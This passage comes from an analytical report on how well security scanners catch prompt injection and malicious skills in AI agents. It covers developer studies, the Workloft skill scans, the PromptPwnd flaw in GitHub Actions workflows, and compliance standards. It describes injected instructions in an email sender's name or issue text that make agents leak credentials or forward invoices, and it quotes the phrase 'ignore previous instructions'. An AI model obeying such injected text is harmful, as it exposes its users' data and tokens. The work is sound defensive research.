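Compared with a line number alone, SpotBugs's text raised the odds of choosing a correct fix by 84%, which would raise a 60% success rate to about 73%. Most of the gain came from one piece of code, which could expose sensitive data in error logs. The result for SonarQube was inconclusive. Experience mattered more than either text, since developers with at least six years had about four times beginners' odds of choosing a correct fix.

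The two experiments' results may differ so much because their comparison groups knew different things. The developers with the original PyCrypto had no sign that anything was wrong, while everyone in the Java experiment knew which line was vulnerable. A warning may therefore help more by pointing to the mistake than by explaining it. This comparison is only suggestive, because developers chose a fix from a list in one experiment and wrote their own in the other.

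How much developers liked an explanation was also a poor guide to whether it helped them. Participants in the Java experiment rated both scanners' explanations above the bare line number, and SonarQube's slightly above SpotBugs's.

A more recent trial has a similar limitation. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes a scanner that uses a language model to identify sources and sinks and to filter out false alerts. Twelve professional developers triaged alerts from this scanner and from an ordinary one. They took an average of 29 seconds per alert with the new scanner, compared with 42 with the ordinary one, and rated their trust in the alerts at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.7. But neither result shows that they judged the alerts correctly, because a developer who trusts a scanner more may also accept a wrong alert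 more quickly.

### False positives in words and in behaviour

Developers often blame false positives for their lack of interest in alerts, but records of their behavior only partly support this. Facebook greatly raised Infer's fix rate without reducing its share of false alerts. At Sun, nearly all of the FindBugs alerts were technically correct, but few were serious. A low false-positive rate is neither enough to make alerts useful nor the only way to get developers to fix them.

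The complaint still has some support. Google abandoned FindBugs in code review after developers lost confidence in it, and Linux developers paid less attention to files where they had already marked alerts as false. The disagreement is probably partly about what "false positive" means. Christakis and Bird define it as a warning about an issue that doesn't occur in practice, while a developer may use the term for any alert that wasted their time. If their respondents had the broader meaning in mind, the limits they gave apply to effective false positives.

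Developers' tolerance for false positives also depends on how easy the alerts are to dismiss. Given a choice, 55% of the Microsoft developers were more willing to deal with false positives that were easy to recognise, while the rest were more willing when the code was critical. A rule that is often wrong but takes five seconds to check might annoy people less than one that is usually right but takes an hour.

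People who use security scanners may be more tolerant of false positives. *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* (Umann and Porkoláb, 2025) reviews six studies of developers, including a 2024 survey with 175 responses from users of security scanners. Respondents who changed their scanner's settings turned rules on more often than they turned them off. Umann and Porkoláb take this to suggest that these users would rather have fewer missed flaws than fewer false positives, the reverse of what earlier surveys found. This evidence is indirect, since someone might turn on a rule only because the default set doesn't cover their framework. Most respondents (54%) didn't configure their scanners at all.

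*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that coding models tend to follow a scanner's alerts even when they are false, whereas developers ignore false alerts and leave working code intact. On one benchmark, about half of the alerts on working programs were false. A model that follows a false alert might, for example, restrict a server to connections from its own machine, and the mistake would only appear after deployment. Telling the model to ignore false alerts wasn't enough to prevent this. Under an independent security check, only 2 of 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement from the scanner's guidance, and the scanner's own results overstated the benefit.

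### An alert about the sender's display name

None of the experiments or usability tests included a prompt-injection alert, so applying their results to one is inference. Suppose GitHub's rule flags the line in the email assistant that pastes the sender's display name into the system prompt. This alert is easy to act on in some ways, because it points to one line, the person who wrote that line may still be working on it, and the documentation suggests a repair. Gorski and colleagues' results suggest that many developers would change the code, but it is much less certain that they would make the right change.

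The developer first has to recognise that an attacker controls the text. Anyone who sends an email can choose their own display name, so a field that looks harmless could contain an instruction to forward invoices. If the code reads the name from a contacts database, the developer also has to find out who can write to that database. A developer who skips these checks may dismiss a correct alert as a false positive.

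How serious the alert is depends on what the agent can do, which the flagged line doesn't show. A hostile name might misfile a few messages if the agent only sorts mail into folders, but it could cause a data leak if the agent can send mail. The sending tool may be in another file, or a colleague may add it months after the developer has dismissed the alert as harmless. In the Java experiment, participants who considered a flaw important were more likely to choose the correct fix. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an alert should list the agent's tools beside the flagged line.

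The third judgment is whether the repair works. For SQL injection, Tahaei and colleagues could mark one answer as correct, a prepared statement (also called a parameterised query). An answer key for the display name would be harder to write. A fixed list of permitted names would be impractical for an assistant that handles mail from strangers. Moving the name to a user-role message clears the alert, but the model may still follow instructions in it. Leaving the name out of the prompt is safer, though the assistant will still read the body of the stranger's email. Experience may help less here than it did with the Java code, because few developers have spent years repairing prompt injection.

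Testing the repair is also harder than it would be for an ordinary flaw. RIPS, one of the scanners in the usability study, can generate an example attack for some of its alerts. With SQL injection, a developer can usually run such an attack before the repair and see it work, then run it again afterwards and see it fail. A model may obey a hostile display name on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Suppose the attack works 5% of the time and the developer tries it ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success at all is:

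0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The developer would have a 60% chance of wrongly concluding that the alert was false. Confirming a repair takes many more attempts. To be 95% confident that an attack works less than 1% of the time, the developer would need about 300 attempts without a success. Even then, the result would apply only to one wording of the attack and one version of the model.

A script could run 300 attempts automatically, but someone would have to write the attack, build a safe copy of the inbox and define what counts as success. Adding better information to the alert would take less effort. In the Microsoft survey, 79% of developers said they would add at least one kind of formal specification to their code, such as a statement of what must be true before a function runs, if it improved a scanner's results. Developers could similarly note that strangers control the display name, or that the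 sending tool requires the owner's approval. The survey answers are again only what developers say they would do, and few of the open-source projects that Beller and colleagues studied had written custom rules.

Without such notes or tests, the developer's one quick way to check the repair is to run the scanner again. Microsoft's developers asked for this kind of fast confirmation. But for the display name, a second scan would confirm only that the text was no longer in the system prompt.

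## Case reports from real agent deployments

Some teams have published reports of running scanners on agents in daily use. A single case can show that something happens, such as a scanner flagging a safe program, but not how often. People are also more likely to write up surprising results than uneventful ones, so scanners that worked without incident are probably underreported.

Most of these reports concern skills, so the question is usually whether a stranger's work is safe to install.

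### How SkillSpector scores a skill

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is a free scanner for skills, with 64 to 71 patterns depending on the version. Some match phrases, such as a command to ignore safety rules, and others match code, such as a script that sends passwords to an outside address. Users can then have a language model judge the context of each alert, which NVIDIA says raises precision to about 87%.

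The scanner adds up points for its alerts: 50 for a critical one, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. Any score above 50 produces the verdict "do not install". In a skill without scripts, one critical alert scores 50 and only gets "caution", while six medium alerts score 60 and get "do not install". A long, careful manual has more places for a pattern to match, so it can score worse than a short attack.

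NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends that teams block a skill's release on any critical or high alert until somebody fixes the problem or formally accepts it.

### Workloft's two scans

In September 2026, Workloft, a small firm that runs its own AI agents, scanned 53 skills with SkillSpector, without the language-model stage. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the scanner marked 15 of them (28%) "do not install". Nearly all 15 were official plugins from the company that makes the agent.

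SkillSpector flagged one plugin for prompt injection because of a line that defended against it. The line was an instruction to treat a folder name like "ignore previous instructions" as only a label, and the scanner matched the quoted phrase. Churchill concluded that the scanner has high recall and low precision, but the scan included no known malicious skills, so it couldn't measure recall.

Churchill advised readers never to let the scanner block installations automatically. By November, Workloft had put it in front of its own skills folder as a gate, with the understanding that a block means a person should look. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, describe a scan of 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. It raised 276 high or critical alerts, and the firm read all of them:

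| Workloft's judgment | Alerts |
|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 0 |
| **Accurate, but a setting the firm keeps on purpose** | 3 |
| **Accurate, and pointing to an outdated practice** | 4 |
| **False** | 269 |

The four useful alerts concerned two old skills that contained instructions to read a credentials file directly. At ten minutes per alert, which is again a guess, reading all 276 would take 46 hours. Most of that work is needed only once, because the firm's nightly scan now reports only alerts that nobody has reviewed. However, the firm set aside another 5,174 high-severity alerts without reading them, all from one rule that matched outside code packaged with two plugins.

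Workloft also planted ten malicious skills of its own, and the gate blocked nine. It missed a JavaScript file that sent the agent's environment settings, which often contain passwords, to a remote server. SkillSpector doesn't trace data through JavaScript, so it rated that file only medium. The firm thinks one of the nine would have passed with different wording.

Workloft wrote the ten planted skills and judged the alerts itself. With only ten skills, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 56% to nearly 100%, even if they were a random sample of real attacks. Real attackers can also run a free scanner on their own work and edit it until it passes.

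As with OpenClaw, the maintainers of a library of research skills spent most of their work on reading false alerts. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 11 of the library's skills had at least one critical alert. Eight of those skills declare that they need a credential, and in their review the maintainers class alerts about a skill reading its own key to call its own service as systematic false positives. They also found one real problem, which they fixed.

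### How likely a blocked skill is to be malicious

Suppose a scanner blocks 90% of malicious skills and 28% of harmless ones. If 1 skill in 20 is malicious, then 10,000 skills include 500 malicious ones, of which the scanner blocks 450. It also blocks 2,660 of the 9,500 harmless ones. A blocked skill is therefore malicious about 14% of the time:

450 ÷ (450 + 2,660) ≈ 0.14

If only 1 in 1,000 skills is malicious, the scanner blocks 9 malicious skills and about 2,797 harmless ones, so about 0.3% of blocked skills are malicious.

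These two rates come from different Workloft scans with different thresholds. The 28% is the share of skills that scored above 50 in September, while the 90% is for blocking on any high or critical alert in November. That stricter gate would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items (38%). Under SkillSpector's own verdict, 4 of the 10 planted skills would have passed. Matching each detection rate to its own threshold makes the results slightly worse:

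| | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked | Chance that a blocked skill is malicious, if 1 in 20 are | If 1 in 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed thresholds** | 90% | 28% | 14% | 0.3% |
| **Any high or critical alert** | 90% | 38% | 11% | 0.2% |
| **Score above 50** | 60% | 28% | 10% | 0.2% |

A gate can be worth having even when nearly all of its blocks are wrong. Suppose a company wants to install 50 skills, and 1 in 1,000 skills is malicious. Without a gate, the company has about a 4.9% chance of installing at least one malicious skill. With the mixed-threshold figures, the gate would wrongly block about 14 skills, which would take a little over two hours to review at ten minutes each. If the reviewer recognises every malicious skill that the gate blocks, the chance falls to about 0.5%. That reduction justifies two hours of review, provided that the scanner really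 detects 90% of malicious skills and the reviewer stays attentive through all the false alarms.

### Measured rates of malicious skills

The figure of 1 in 20 is widely repeated. Churchill credits it to NVIDIA, which describes it as the share of skills with "likely malicious intent" and credits it to *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). That paper reports that 5.2% of skills had high-severity findings, which careless code can produce as easily as an attacker can.

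Several groups have tried to count skills that are actually malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, started with 98,380 skills, used patterns and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious ones, and ran those in an isolated environment with fake credentials. They confirmed 157 as malicious, and the marketplaces removed all of them. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a search of 150,108 skills in which two reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 skills that hid an attack inside apparently useful functions.

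Two other counts come from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, analysed the marketplace's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills. They also cite an earlier audit by Koi Research, a security company, which found a far higher rate:

| | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, hidden attacks only** | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% |
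| **Liu and colleagues** | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| ***MalSkills*** | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| **Koc and colleagues, automated verdicts** | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |
| **Koi Research** | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |

With the mixed-threshold figures, a blocked skill would be malicious between 0.2% and 1% of the time at the first four rates, and about 30% of the time at Koi Research's rate. Which figure applies depends heavily on where a team gets its skills and whether somebody is currently flooding that marketplace with malicious ones. A team that installs only official plugins probably faces a lower rate than any of these.

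The low counts are also minimums, since each search could miss attacks. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious, and classified 93% as dormant malware that didn't activate during a 60-second test. If the same share of all the unconfirmed skills were dormant malware, about 4% of skills would be malicious, which is close to 1 in 20 after all. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the other large searches, and Liu and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the number of dormant threats is unknown.

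In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,887 cases in which both Cisco's skill scanner and a language model had flagged a skill. They had a model compare each skill with the project it came from, and only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Some of the other cases may also have been attacks, because the model read only short extracts from each project and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The check cost about one cent per skill, so it is a cheap way to shorten the list a person has to read.

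### Detection outside Workloft's test

SkillSpector did much worse on ClawHub than on Workloft's planted skills. It raised alerts on 33% of the skills that the marketplace had judged clean, but on only 14 of the 206 (7%) judged malicious. Koc and colleagues explain that SkillSpector mainly examined instructions and declared permissions, while the malicious content was mostly in bundled program files. VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the same 206.

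The 7% may be too low. A language model produced the marketplace's verdicts, using the scanners' results as part of its evidence. Koc and colleagues also count a missing scan result as no alert, so some of the 192 apparent misses may be skills that SkillSpector never finished scanning. But if the true detection rate were near 7%, the gate in the 50-skill example would lower the company's risk only from 4.9% to about 4.6%.

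*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three off-the-shelf skill scanners on 9,740 skills, 7,505 of them malicious. The settings that produced few false alarms detected only a small fraction of the malicious skills, and the more sensitive scanner raised many false alarms. MalSkills reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that already run security checks. These checks therefore miss some attacks, but the count doesn't show how many they stop.

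### A harmless test skill in June 2026

In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a harmless test skill to see how far it would spread. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but a security firm has a reason to publicise a large number.

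A check at installation can't cover content that an agent fetches later. Adding patterns wouldn't help, because the scanner can only read what exists when it runs. Protecting against that content requires limits that apply while the agent is running.

A skill can also change after its scan, because some marketplaces link to its GitHub project instead of keeping a copy. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects, affecting 121 skills, that an attacker could have taken over, and reserved the account names to prevent this. Storing a fixed copy of each skill, as ClawHub does, makes users more likely to install the scanned version.

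### Prompt injection in automated build workflows

The strongest case for rules comes from GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's tests, releases and housekeeping automatically. Projects describe these jobs in workflow files, and many have added an agent that reads and labels each new issue. In December 2025, Aikido, a security company, reported that several workflows pasted an issue's title and text straight into the agent's prompt and also gave the agent access tokens and tools that could change the project. In some of those projects, anyone who could open an issue could therefore try to give the agent instructions.

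In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes finding this flaw in the project for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Using a private copy and test credentials, Daelman got the agent to reveal the credentials. Aikido reported the flaw, Google fixed it within four days, and Aikido released free rules that detect the pattern. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* gives the same sequence, but its account of the fix comes from Daelman. Neither source says whether a rule found the flaw or Aikido wrote the rules afterwards. The case is good evidence that the flaw has a recognisable pattern, but weaker evidence that a scanner would have found it first.

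A larger study also suggests that rules can find such flaws. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a tool that traces outside text into an agent's prompt, and the agent's reply into later scripts. The tool raised 519 alerts on 13,392 workflows, and the researchers themselves judged 496 of the alerts exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Even a much harsher reviewer would probably have found a higher precision than the 12% on OpenClaw.

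Workflow files suit this kind of analysis unusually well because GitHub uses standard names for an issue's title and text, the prompt has its own labelled field, and the file often specifies who can start the job and what the agent may do. The email assistant has no such file describing the route from its inbox to its outbox.

Aikido's simpler rules did much worse on the same workflows, raising 1,658 alerts and covering 73 of the 496 confirmed flaws. This comparison favours the researchers' tool, because that tool found all the confirmed flaws. A breakdown by type is more informative. Aikido's rules found 73 of the 103 flaws (71%) in which outside text reaches an agent that can act on it directly. Of the 419 flaws in which a later script acts on the model's reply, they found only a few, all of which also belonged to the first type.

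### Who repaired the workflows

Wang, Hou and colleagues prioritized 187 of the 343 previously unreported flaws, all in projects that seemed to be in use. They formally reported the 85 in projects that had a private channel for security reports. Maintainers sent 26 responses, and the researchers list 21 flaws as fixed, 3 as accepted and 2 as acknowledged. The repaired projects include the medical-imaging tool nnU-Net and a mobile-security guide from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security standards. OpenAI acknowledged a flaw in the workflow that labels issues for its Codex agent.

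If all 21 repairs followed formal reports, a quarter of those reports led to a fix, about twice the share for TaintP2X's reports, which also came from strangers. Another 153 of the 496 flaws were already publicly known and still unrepaired when the researchers checked. Google's December repair didn't remove the pattern from all of its projects. The researchers later found a similar flaw in an example workflow for the component that runs Gemini CLI on GitHub, and Google has since fixed that flaw too.

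Some repairs would satisfy a simple rule without removing the danger. Wang, Hou and colleagues suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and having it fetch the text with a restricted command. The prompt then contains no outside text for a rule to match, but the model still reads whatever a stranger wrote in the issue. Daelman found that when a project let anyone start its Claude Code agent, an attacker could almost always get it to leak a privileged token, even if the agent fetched the text itself. Wang, Hou and colleagues also recommend limiting who can start the agent, cutting its permissions and checking its output against a fixed list. These measures help even if the model obeys the attacker.

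Default restrictions protected more workflows than checks written by workflow authors. Of 881 workflows in which outside text could reach a model, 335 were safe because the component that runs the agent restricted who could start it, and 56 were safe because the workflow's author had written an effective check (some had both). GitHub's own AI component accounted for 393 of the 496 confirmed flaws. Making it ignore strangers' issues by default would probably protect far more projects than the 21 individual repairs, but it would also stop the component from sorting those issues, which many public projects installed it to do.

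## Whether passing a required check goes with better security

A workflow that ignores issues filed by strangers by default is safer whether or not anyone has scanned it. But a customer deciding whether to buy an agent can't easily see such defaults, and may ask for a scan report instead. The report helps that customer only if teams that can produce one tend to build safer agents. No one seems to have studied this for agents, so the evidence comes from ordinary software and from organisations such as hospitals and payment companies.

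### From a rule to a line in a report

Suppose a customer asks the email assistant's developer to show that the product addresses the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks that OWASP published in December 2025. The list begins with goal hijacking, which includes indirect prompt injection. The developer runs a scanner whose vendor has assigned each rule to one of the ten categories. The scan raises no alerts about goal hijacking, so the developer's report lists that category as covered, with no open issues. The customer's auditor finds an entry for each of the ten categories and accepts the report.

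The vendor calls a category "covered" if at least one rule exists for it, but the customer probably takes the word to mean that the agent resists that kind of attack. Suppose there are ten categories, each containing ten equally common kinds of attack. A scanner with one rule per category, each catching every attack of one kind, would cover all ten categories but catch only 10 of the 100 kinds of attack. A scanner that caught every attack in two categories would catch 20 of the 100 kinds, but its report would show coverage of 2 out of 10 categories.

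Zhang and colleagues list Agent Audit's OWASP coverage as "10/10", compared with about 1/10 for Semgrep. But 28 of Agent Audit's 57 rules concern just three categories (supply chains, tool misuse and privileges), and the tool doesn't run or simulate prompt-injection attacks. Some categories are also barely suited to code rules. One concerns agents that exploit a person's trust, for example by persuading the owner to approve a harmful action. A rule could check that the code includes an approval step, but not whether the owner reads the screen before approving.

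Agent Audit lets a team suppress individual rules, exclude folders and report only new alerts. These options are useful in daily work, but they mean a category can have no alerts because the code is sound, the rule missed something, or somebody turned the rule off. An auditor would have to read the settings file to find out whether the rule was turned off.

Many auditors may treat security standards as line-by-line checklists. All four compliance experts consulted for *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) had seen auditors do this. Compliance can also have legal value even if it doesn't prevent attacks. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes an Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have suitable controls in place, such as those in a framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

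### What four standards and laws ask for

A text can ask a team to check its code, to act on the results, or to show that its software resists attack. Four that developers of agents may encounter differ considerably:

| | Check the code | Act on the results | Resist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, version 1.1 (2022)** | Choose human review, automated analysis or both | Record and triage the issues found | Decide whether to test the running software, and document any tests |
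| **PCI DSS, version 4.0.1 (2024)** | Review custom software before release | Make corrections before release | Run penetration tests at least yearly, and repeat them after repairs |
| **EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024)** | Test and review security regularly, by any effective method | Repair vulnerabilities without delay | Limit the ways in and the damage an incident can do |
| **EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024)** | No code check named | Take suitable measures against attacks specific to AI | Withstand outsiders' attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance |

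None of the four requires a static-analysis rule for prompt injection. A routine CodeQL scan could help meet the first column but would be weak evidence for the third. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, is the only one that explicitly requires penetration tests, in which testers attack the system. It applies to organisations that handle card data or could affect its security, so it doesn't cover most email assistants.

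Article 15 comes closest to describing the attack on the email assistant, since a hostile message alters what the system does. But its examples are poisoned training data and inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, and it doesn't mention prompt injection. It also covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an assistant that summarises mail probably isn't one.

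Whether and when these texts apply matters to anyone who cites them as a reason to scan. NIST's framework is voluntary, but US agencies began asking suppliers to attest that they follow its practices after a 2021 executive order. Since January 2026, each agency has decided for itself whether to ask. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities began on September 11, 2026, but most of its other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Article 15 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so a company should check the latest consolidated text.

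### Gaps in the standards themselves

Stevens and colleagues wanted to know what could go wrong at an organisation that followed a standard to the letter and did nothing more. At least three researchers read each of three US standards line by line and recorded 148 problems. They then asked experts on each standard to judge some of them:

| | Problems found | Problems experts judged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
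| **Rules for federal tax data** | 81 | 20 | 17 |
| **PCI DSS (2016 version)** | 46 | 20 | 18 |
| **Electric-grid standard** | 21 | 9 | 1 |

The experts called another ten problems plausible and rejected three. The confirmed share is 73%, but the researchers mostly chose the more serious problems for this check, so that share may not hold for the other 99. The share also depended heavily on which expert did the review. The electric grid expert had helped write that group of standards, and pointed out that other documents in the group close some of the gaps.

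Some PCI DSS audit checks applied only to organisations that already had a particular protection, such as automated monitoring, so organisations without it could not fail them. Code scanning has a similar problem, because a developer who turns on a prompt-injection rule gets alerts to explain to an auditor, while one who leaves it off gets a clean report. The electric-grid expert also complained that the regulator fines organisations even when they report their own violations, which discourages them from looking for any.

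PCI DSS also set no deadline for fixing problems found in a penetration test. An assessor told the researchers that organisations often put off these fixes, then assign one or two people to work on them full time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Stevens and colleagues also cite the retailer Target, which passed its PCI audit in September 2013 and had a large data breach that November. One breach doesn't show that the audits are useless, because they may have prevented others.

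The study shows how compliant organisations can be vulnerable, but it doesn't compare them with organisations that ignore standards. Many organisations also do more than a standard requires. New York City's cyber-security agency had closed some of the gaps with its own controls. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) examines how other organisations do the same. The standards can also improve. The group revising PCI DSS told the researchers it had already extended the standard's protections beyond the part of the network that holds card data.

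### Voluntary and forced investment in hospitals

Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared security investments that US hospitals made before a problem occurred with those they made in response to one. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years (Johnson, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*), from 2005 to 2009 (Temple University, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*). Proactive investments were associated with lower rates of security failure than reactive ones. But external pressure, such as regulation, weakened the benefit of proactive investments, and Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones.

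A hospital that chooses to invest can buy what it needs and has a reason to maintain it, while one that is required to invest may buy whatever satisfies the rule. But hospitals that invest voluntarily may have better staff, who would have prevented some breaches anyway. The study can't fully separate these explanations because nobody randomly assigned hospitals to invest or not. Disclosed breaches are also an imperfect measure of security, since a hospital with better security may notice more of its breaches.

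Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) also studied US hospitals. They distinguish symbolic from substantive adoption of security practices, and argue that hospitals that adopt them more symbolically benefit differently. Symbolic adoption is close to checkbox compliance. A scanner is easy to adopt this way because it can run on every change without anyone reading the results.

Requirements may still help organisations that start with little security. Kroll (2014), a consultancy whose survey data Kwon and Johnson used in a related study, reports that regulatory compliance improved the protection of patient information at the worst hospitals. Hospitals that maintained and regularly updated a security plan got "far more from their security investments". If agents are similar, a required scan would help most where developers have never heard of prompt injection, and add little for a team that already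 tests its own agent with attacks.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware defences, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews the organisation's self-assessment, while a higher level adds independent testing. Some government contracts require certification, and 35% of the users surveyed for Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) gave this as their main reason for first getting certified.

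The evaluation repeats a government figure, based on 2022 data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber-insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, later said that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim. It attributes this figure to the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. In a 2024 speech, a UK minister treated the 92% as proof that the scheme improves security. Tech Monitor, however, complains that the NCSC cites its statistics without sources.

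Careful organisations could produce the same pattern by choosing to join. Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that users "may be more predisposed to being cyber secure", and the users themselves thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the protections anyway. Suppose a careful firm has a 1% chance of making a claim each year, a careless firm has a 10% chance, and certification changes neither. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of uncertified ones are, the claim rates are:

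Certified: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

Uncertified: 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 10% = 7.3%

If the firms that get certified are those already likely to make fewer claims, certified firms could make 80% fewer claims even though the scheme had prevented none. Few enough firms are certified to leave plenty of room for such selection. CyberSmart, which sells certification, estimates that the certificates issued in the year to June 2026 covered 3.26% of UK businesses with employees.

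But this explanation requires a very large difference between firms. Even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified one careless, careless firms would have to claim five times as often to produce the 80% gap, and 12.5 times as often to produce the 92% gap. The scheme probably prevents some attacks, but fewer than the headline figures would imply. Claims from the 35% who joined mainly to win government contracts would be more informative, because those organisations are less likely to have joined out of caution.

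Claims are also an imperfect count of attacks, because a firm that received its cover free may forget about it, and a firm that paid for a policy may have expected to need it. Other evidence on incidents is thin. In the speech, the minister said that organisations experience fewer incidents through their suppliers when they require suppliers to be certified. But in the evaluation, only 8% of users who answered a question about this had noticed a reduction, while 35% hadn't and 57% couldn't tell.

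A 2015 technical test avoids the problem of who joins the scheme. Pye Tait Consulting reports that the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities in that test, and that none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence for the controls themselves, provided that certified organisations really apply them.

Cyber Essentials requires organisations to have protections in place, while a scanning requirement may only make them look for problems. To pass Cyber Essentials, an organisation has to install its security updates, and running a program that lists the missing ones isn't enough. The closest equivalent for the email assistant would be requiring it to ask its owner before sending anything to a new address. The scheme's results therefore support requiring safeguards more than requiring scans.

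Organisations can also hold a broader certificate without having all the basic controls in place. The evaluation surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, an international certificate for managing information security, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

### Practice scores and reported vulnerabilities

Open-source projects allow much larger comparisons because their security practices and reported flaws are public. The free tool OpenSSF Scorecard rates projects on 18 practices, such as reviewing code before merging it, and combines the results into a score out of 10. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found that packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, although they had expected fewer. Each additional point was associated with about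 half a vulnerability more.

Good practices are very unlikely to have made these packages less secure. A vulnerability enters the records only if somebody finds and reports it, and more people look for vulnerabilities in popular packages. The packages in the study averaged 72 million downloads. Zahan and colleagues also cite research on OpenMRS, a medical-records system, in which five detection methods found 1,047 vulnerabilities when the public list had 11. A project's count therefore depends partly on how hard people search.

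The study could also have missed a benefit because it included only the 2,422 packages with at least one reported vulnerability. A package whose good practices had prevented every flaw couldn't appear in it.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the comparison on 146,951 projects that publish JavaScript packages. They adjusted for differences such as age, size and popularity, and counted only vulnerabilities that were still open. This time, higher scores went with fewer vulnerabilities. But the score itself includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities, so projects with many of them lose points. They don't say that they removed this check from the overall score, so some of this association may be circular.

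They also analysed 12 practices separately, without that item. Using a static-analysis tool wasn't among the five practices that best predicted the number of open vulnerabilities, and practices outside the top five had almost no predictive value. This is only weak evidence against scanners, because the count included flaws in other packages that a project relies on, which scanning the project's own code wouldn't remove. The static-analysis item also records whether a project uses a scanner, not whether anyone acts on the alerts, and a compliance report that only proves a scan took place has the same limitation.

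In one analysis, projects with higher scores replaced vulnerable packages sooner, but when Zahan and Williams matched projects with similar characteristics, the higher-scoring ones took about 75 days longer. The researchers also warn that projects with better practices may differ in ways the study couldn't measure, such as expertise or money.

Reported vulnerabilities would be an even worse measure of security for agents, since a team could have none on record and still have an agent that forwards invoices to anyone who asks.

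### Signs that a team uses its scanner

A customer who wants more than a clean report can ask for the records behind it. Suppose two teams each had 40 alerts in the past year, and both now pass with none open. These numbers are invented:

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts repaired** | 26 | 5 |
| **Alerts suppressed** | 14 | 35 |
| **Usual reason for suppression** | "Value comes from a fixed list" | "False positive" |
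| **Rules switched off** | None | Two, a week before the audit |
| **Repairs tested by attack** | 9 | 0 |

The second team's 35 suppressions don't prove that it ignored its scanner, since Workloft also judged nearly all of its serious alerts false. The reasons given for the suppressions are more revealing than their number. A reviewer can check a reason like "value comes from a fixed list" against the code, but "false positive" gives them nothing specific to check.

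Teams also need to explain the rules they have switched off. They may have a good reason to drop a noisy rule, but a category whose only rule is off shouldn't count as covered. The history of the settings file usually shows who made the change and when. Turning off two rules a week before an audit looks much worse than turning them off after a month of false alerts.

When some alerts are still open, their age is more useful than the average time to close an alert, because the average leaves them out. If most alerts are closed in the few weeks before each audit, the team is probably working to the inspection schedule that Stevens and colleagues describe. A burst of closures can also follow the release of a new rule, so a reviewer should compare the closing dates with the rule's release date.

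Attack tests are the strongest of these signs because they measure what the agent does rather than what the scanner reports. A useful record includes the attack's wording, the model version, and the number of attempts and successes before and after the repair. These tests take time, so a team might reasonably limit them to repairs that protect tools that can send messages, delete data or run commands.

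Teams may learn to make these records look good too, especially if auditors publish what they look for. Specific reasons for suppressions are easy to write with a language model, whether or not they are true. It is harder to prepare for an auditor who picks a few closed alerts without warning and asks to see the attacks rerun.

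## How to test whether the rules reduce successful attacks

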